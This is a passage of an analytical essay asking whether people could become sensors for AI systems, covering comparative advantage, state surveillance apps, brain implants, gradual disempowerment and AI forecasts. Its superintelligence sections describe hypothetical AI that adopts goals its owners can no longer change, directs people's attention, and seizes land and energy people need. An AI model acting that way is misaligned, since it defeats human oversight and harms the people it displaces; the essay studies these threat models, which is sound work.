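The cost of replacing people with sensors is harder to estimate in places where people object to being recorded. A family may tell a visiting nurse about a problem at home but refuse a camera in the bedroom. If the law protects that choice, the nurse keeps her role for as long as the law holds, however little the camera costs.

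### Comparative advantage

Even if machines became better and faster at every job, people might still have work because of *comparative advantage*, a principle David Ricardo explained in 1817 using trade between countries. The one with the comparative advantage in a job is whoever gives up least by doing it, who may not be whoever does it best. The invented figures below compare one machine with one person.

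| In one hour | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Road inspections | 100 | 5 |
| Repair plans | 200 | 1 |

The machine is better than the person at both inspecting roads and writing repair plans. But in the time it takes each of them to do one inspection, the machine could write two plans, while the person could write only a fifth of one. If she spends an hour inspecting roads, she saves the machine three minutes, in which it can write ten more plans. Both sides can gain if the machine's owner pays her less than those ten plans are worth.

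The economics writer Noah Smith used this principle in 2024 to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI became, provided that computing power stayed scarce. The condition is crucial. Her hour replaces one twentieth of a machine hour, so nobody would pay her more than

wage limit = (5 ÷ 100) × value of a machine hour

If machines are scarce and an hour of their time is worth $400, she can earn up to $20. If companies can build as many as they like for $2 an hour, the limit is 10 cents. She still has a comparative advantage at that rate, but she can't live on the pay. The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a general model in which wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Smith expects some limit on computing power to remain, and governments could impose one. A superintelligence that could design and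 build its own chips and power stations would make that limit less certain.

The principle can also fail if the cost of keeping people alive rises. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year growing food and would earn $20,000 covered in solar panels for a data centre. Its owner will switch unless food becomes much more expensive. If a worker's food and rent then come to $30 for every hour she works, a wage of $20 an hour won't cover them.

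Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses still did some jobs relatively well, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, stable and land. People are in a better position because they can own land and shares and vote for taxes that support them. Those protections would keep them alive even if the system had no use for their work.

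Comparative advantage also doesn't imply that people would do the sensing. The person in the example inspects roads only because the invented figures make her relatively better at that. If she could write 20 repair plans an hour instead of one, she would give up four plans for each inspection and the machine would give up only two, so she would write the plans and the machine would inspect the roads.

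## Scenarios in which people become input channels

People could end up mainly supplying information to AI systems even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Companies, employers, governments and doctors were already doing things in 2026 that could lead there, though each would use the commuter differently. An autonomous superintelligence might also keep people as observers, or stop using them.

### Users of a company's AI services

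The commuter already has a phone and an assistant. Wearable cameras are spreading too. EssilorLuxottica, which makes smart glasses with Meta, said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Suppose she buys a pair because they remind her of people's names. One morning her assistant detects that traffic near the underpass has stopped and asks what she can see. She says the road is flooded, and the company tells other drivers. A few years later she answers dozens of such questions a day and hardly notices them.

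The technology for this mostly exists, but the business model doesn't. Alphabet still earns most of its revenue from advertising, so the commuter mainly gives it her attention. She would become mainly an input channel only if her answers were worth more to the company than her attention. The glasses could also make her answers unnecessary. If software can recognise the flood in their video, the camera does the sensing and she only has to wear them.

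### Workers directed by AI agents

Couriers and drivers already take instructions from software that decides who gets which job. In October 2025, Uber announced that some American drivers could earn extra money in its app from small jobs for AI developers, such as recording speech or uploading photographs. AI agents themselves still seem to hire very few people. Three things would have to happen next:

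1. Delivery and inspection companies let customers' agents book workers directly.
2. The agents find many questions that a quick visit answers more cheaply than a camera, such as whether a shop has reopened.
3. Some workers spend most of their day on these visits, and each answer determines where an agent sends them next.

Demand for people's observations is missing, because AI agents may have more use for their physical work. In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo confirmed that it was testing payments to DoorDash couriers in Atlanta for closing car doors that passengers had left open. The cars could detect an open door but couldn't close it.

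Better AI could raise or lower demand for people as input channels. More capable agents could run more projects in the physical world and so order more errands. But agents that could interpret photographs reliably would need someone to carry the camera, not to judge what it showed.

### A state that monitors its population

China has some of the best-documented systems for monitoring a population with AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the "City Brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district. The system tracks 150 "vital signs" of the district, including emergency calls, visitors to parks and breaches of waste rules. By 2021 it was linked to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023, one town in the district ordered software that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered and could pass it up to the City Brain.

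In February 2025, the city of Hangzhou announced that its City Brain had begun using the language model DeepSeek-R1 to help process data, and many local police forces made similar announcements that year. A county force in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements by combining video with data from other sensors.

Ryan and colleagues didn't check the claims in detail, and they acknowledge that the officials who buy these systems and the companies that sell them have reasons to exaggerate. The OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the monitoring of minority languages as a harm that is already happening. But the entry seems to rely at least partly on press coverage of the same study, so it adds little independent evidence. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance*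 (2025) reports that the China analyst Bill Bishop saw a similar change in a Communist Party leadership meeting, where AI appeared as a "functional instrument of social control".

Most people in such a network are observed by its cameras and don't serve as its sense organs. The cameras record a pedestrian on a Pudong street in the same way they record a flooded underpass.

Some governments use people as observers. In March 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, an Iranian app that police and approved members of the public use to report women seen in vehicles without a headscarf. The user enters the time, place and number plate. The app then alerts the police and can trigger a text message to the car's owner. The person reporting is a sensor in a fairly full sense, because they have noticed something and judged that it breaks a rule.

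US immigration officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people's faces and search for them in government databases. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. An officer is a d-node because he chooses whom to photograph and acts on the result, but the phone's camera does the sensing and his main job is enforcement.

Neither app is a citywide network like Pudong's. For this scenario to develop from either one, a government would first have to connect its agencies' databases. Officials could use a language model to search all of them with one question, and the system would prompt informants to go and look where the records had gaps. A large part of the population would then have to inform routinely. Ryan and colleagues report that combining data across departments and places is at least as hard as collecting it, so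 even the connected databases are some way off.

A state can recruit informants without AI. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 189,000 unofficial informants, roughly one for every 87 people. Good cameras could reduce the need for them, although informants can still report what someone said at dinner. Censorship also still relies partly on people. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for Chinese content censors and found that AI does much of the work, while human reviewers supply political and cultural judgement. They expect better AI to reduce the need for these reviewers.

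This scenario doesn't require two-way feedback, since a camera can film people who never learn of it, but feedback often occurs in practice. During China's 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns, police traced even protesters who had covered their faces, and visited them at home with warnings. Schneider points out that a state can control people simply by letting them know it is watching. People who change their behaviour for that reason are d-nodes, but the change makes them more obedient, not better at observing.

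### People joined by implants

In 2026, people with brain implants were mostly paralysed patients in small trials. For implants to turn people into input channels, regulators would have to approve them for healthy people, and many healthy people would have to accept brain surgery. A company would also have to send their brain responses to its servers continuously and build a service that depended on this data. Schneider thinks that implants may stay limited to medical use, and that chips might disrupt consciousness if they were placed in the parts of the brain responsible for it. Implants made of living brain tissue could avoid that problem, but wouldn't provide a wireless connection by themselves.

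The company would also need a reason to read someone's brain instead of asking her. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported results in 2012 that suggest one possible reason. A camera and software picked out possible threats in a wide landscape, and a person viewed the images in quick succession while wearing a cap of electrodes, which didn't require surgery. The brain produces a characteristic signal when someone spots something important. Using these signals reduced false alarms from 810 an hour with the software alone to five.

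In that system the camera served as the eye, and the person recognised what it had captured. This made sense because computers were poor at image recognition at the time. They are far better at it now, so a network today would need a harder task to make brain responses worth collecting, and faster implants wouldn't create one.

### A superintelligence that keeps people as observers

The announcement of Schneider's 2022 lecture described something close to this. The starting point in 2026 is a group of savant systems that companies mostly control, in several networks. Every step after that is still missing:

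1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It becomes the network that people connect to, or takes that network over.
3. It pursues goals of its own, and its owners can no longer change them.
4. People stay connected, and it directs what they pay attention to.
5. Their reports remain worth more to it than the cost of getting them, even after it has had time to build its own sensors.

People often argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, just as we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks this argument is broadly wrong. Ants could do plenty of useful jobs for us, such as cleaning narrow pipes or spying. In her view, we don't hire them mainly because we can't talk to them, whereas a superintelligence could talk to us.

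Her argument shows that a huge gap in ability doesn't rule out trade, but it gives less reason to expect that trade to last. We would pay ants to inspect pipes because we have no machine as small, cheap and agile as an ant. A superintelligence that could build such machines might have no similar need for people. Trade would also require it to respect people's right to refuse, since otherwise it could take what it wanted.

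A superintelligence might keep people for other reasons. If its makers had given it some concern for human beings, it might let them contribute because they enjoyed doing so. It might also watch people closely, as Pudong's cameras do, to make sure they didn't interfere with its plans, but that wouldn't make them its sense organs.

### A superintelligence that stops using people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have no use for people. This scenario starts from the same 2026 systems and requires the same first steps. People might supply the superintelligence with information for a while. It would then build better instruments, find that people's reports were no longer worth collecting, and take the land and energy that people need and use them for something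 else.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the book's website, gives the example of chess, where a person working with a program used to be valuable but such a team now plays worse than the program alone. The page also argues that thinking differently from machines would not keep people useful, because a superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than people do and use less energy. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the site, adds that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

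Chess is a weak guide to sensing because the program can see the whole board. The point about varied minds is stronger, since it applies to judgement as well as speed. But people could remain in use without being the best source, as long as their reports took almost no resources to collect. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to claim that keeping people around would have some drawback for a superintelligence, and that it wouldn't care enough about people to accept that drawback.

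A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These are serious gaps in the case for extinction, but they matter less here because a superintelligence could stop using people as sensors without killing them.

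### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also become unnecessary before any superintelligence exists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also need human labour and thought, which is a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. AI could remove that need without anyone intending it.

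Suppose a chain of cafés replaces its staff with machines because its rivals have done so. The staff earn less, so they spend less and pay less tax. When many companies do the same, the state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to fund schools. If AI also runs its police, the state no longer needs officers who might refuse to break up a protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-rich states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Labour currently receives about 60% of US national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the change would have to be enormous.

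Disempowerment need not look like a disaster at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

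If institutions serve people because they need something from them, being an input channel might offer some protection, since the system would still need us for information. The protection would probably be weak. Café staff can strike, but a commuter whose phone reports her location can stop it only by giving up the phone. A state that needed only this kind of data would depend on its citizens much as an oil state depends on its wells. Informants and hired observers would have more leverage because they could refuse to look, or lie about what they saw.

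Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out conflict. He reads Kulveit and colleagues' account as one in which feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects social movements, political backlash and dislike of the technology to slow, redirect or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

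The objection is fair to the main story, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They think companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't, and they propose several countermeasures while admitting that nobody has a convincing plan. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it will succeed. The two views are compatible if timing matters. People can resist most effectively while companies still need their labour and governments still need their taxes, so a backlash in the next few years would have more effect than one that came after those needs had ended.

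### What each scenario requires

The table lists what would have to be true for each scenario to happen. "Not needed" means that the scenario could happen either way.

| Requirement | Company users | Directed workers | State monitoring | Implants | Superintelligence keeps people | Superintelligence drops people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Savant | Savant | Savant | Savant | Superintelligent | Superintelligent |
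| One network or several | Several will do | Several will do | Several will do | Several will do | One that includes both the AI and its observers | Either |
| Leashed or autonomous | Leashed | Either | Leashed | Either | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Two-way feedback | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| People serve mainly as input | Yes | Yes | Yes, though often only as the people observed | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
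| People supply it better or more cheaply than devices | Yes | Yes | Only for informants | Yes | Yes | No longer true |
| Both remain true under superintelligence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Must be false |

The company, worker and state scenarios are the nearest, and none of them needs a superintelligence or a unified network. A courier could take orders from twenty unconnected agents and spend her whole day looking at things for them. These scenarios are also easier to reach because they can be temporary. For example, people could serve mainly as input for ten years and then be replaced by cheaper cameras.

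The scenario in which a superintelligence keeps people requires a superintelligence, a single network that includes people, goals of its own, feedback and all three added premises. Evidence for the near scenarios therefore gives this scenario little support.

### What forecasts of advanced AI cover

Published forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do, and the dates depend heavily on how those abilities are defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about artificial general intelligence. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimate when AI will pass particular sets of tests. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, so the answers don't reflect recent progress.

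| Forecasters | What the AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if so, most likely around 2050 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
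| Grace and colleagues' researchers, 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 50% chance by 2047 |

The institute's date is a median, so half of the probability falls after 2050. Together, the institute's two figures imply about a 40% chance that such an AI will exist by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The Metaculus date is much earlier partly because a system could pass a fixed set of tests and still fall short of good professionals in many jobs.

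None of these is a forecast that people will become a superintelligence's sense organs. The institute's standard leaves out physical work, so an AI could meet it and still be worse than people at some things. The AI also wouldn't have to be part of a global network.

The definition in the 2023 survey counts against the sense-organ claim. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can also observe better and more cheaply. The survey excluded only tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. So when that forecast comes true, people will lose the cost advantage that the claim relies on, at least for paid work.

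Forecasts can also affect what happens. Jedlička compares expectations about AI with a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI exists. A forecast could also make its own outcome less likely. If people came to believe that their glasses were turning them into a company's sensors, many might stop wearing them.

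### Signs to look for

Each scenario would leave traces that outsiders could check, although a secret state network would hide many of its own.

| Scenario | Would make it more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Company users | A large company pays users or cuts their bills for answering its assistant's questions about their surroundings | Tests show that the company's services work just as well without users' reports |
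| Directed workers | Audited payments show AI agents ordering thousands of visits a month just to have someone look | Agents order the same checks from drones instead |
| State monitoring | A government connects an informants' app to a citywide AI system that tells informants where to look | A court stops the police from combining their databases |
| Implants | Regulators approve a brain implant for healthy people | A button or a cap of electrodes gives the network the same information |
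| Superintelligence keeps people | As AI agents improve, they choose human observers more often even where devices cost the same | As agents improve, they choose human observers less often |
| Superintelligence drops people | Networks lose nothing when their owners replace people's reports with sensors, on one kind of question after another | Some reports from people stay irreplaceable however good the sensors become |

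Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of people's wider influence. They would track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, count the major business decisions that AI systems make, and add up the money these systems spend without supervision. The spending figure would be especially useful here if it also showed what the money bought. A fall in labour's share would be ambiguous on its own, because trade, monopolies and tax rules also affect it.

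Researchers could test the last two scenarios on a small scale now. They could give an AI agent $100 and a list of questions about a city, and let it pay people or rent cameras and drones to find the answers, at real prices. If prices stayed the same but agents' spending on people fell from $60 to $20 over two years, better AI would be reducing the demand for human observers. A superintelligence might choose differently from any system researchers can test, but a steady trend across several generations of agents would be better evidence than an analogy with ants.
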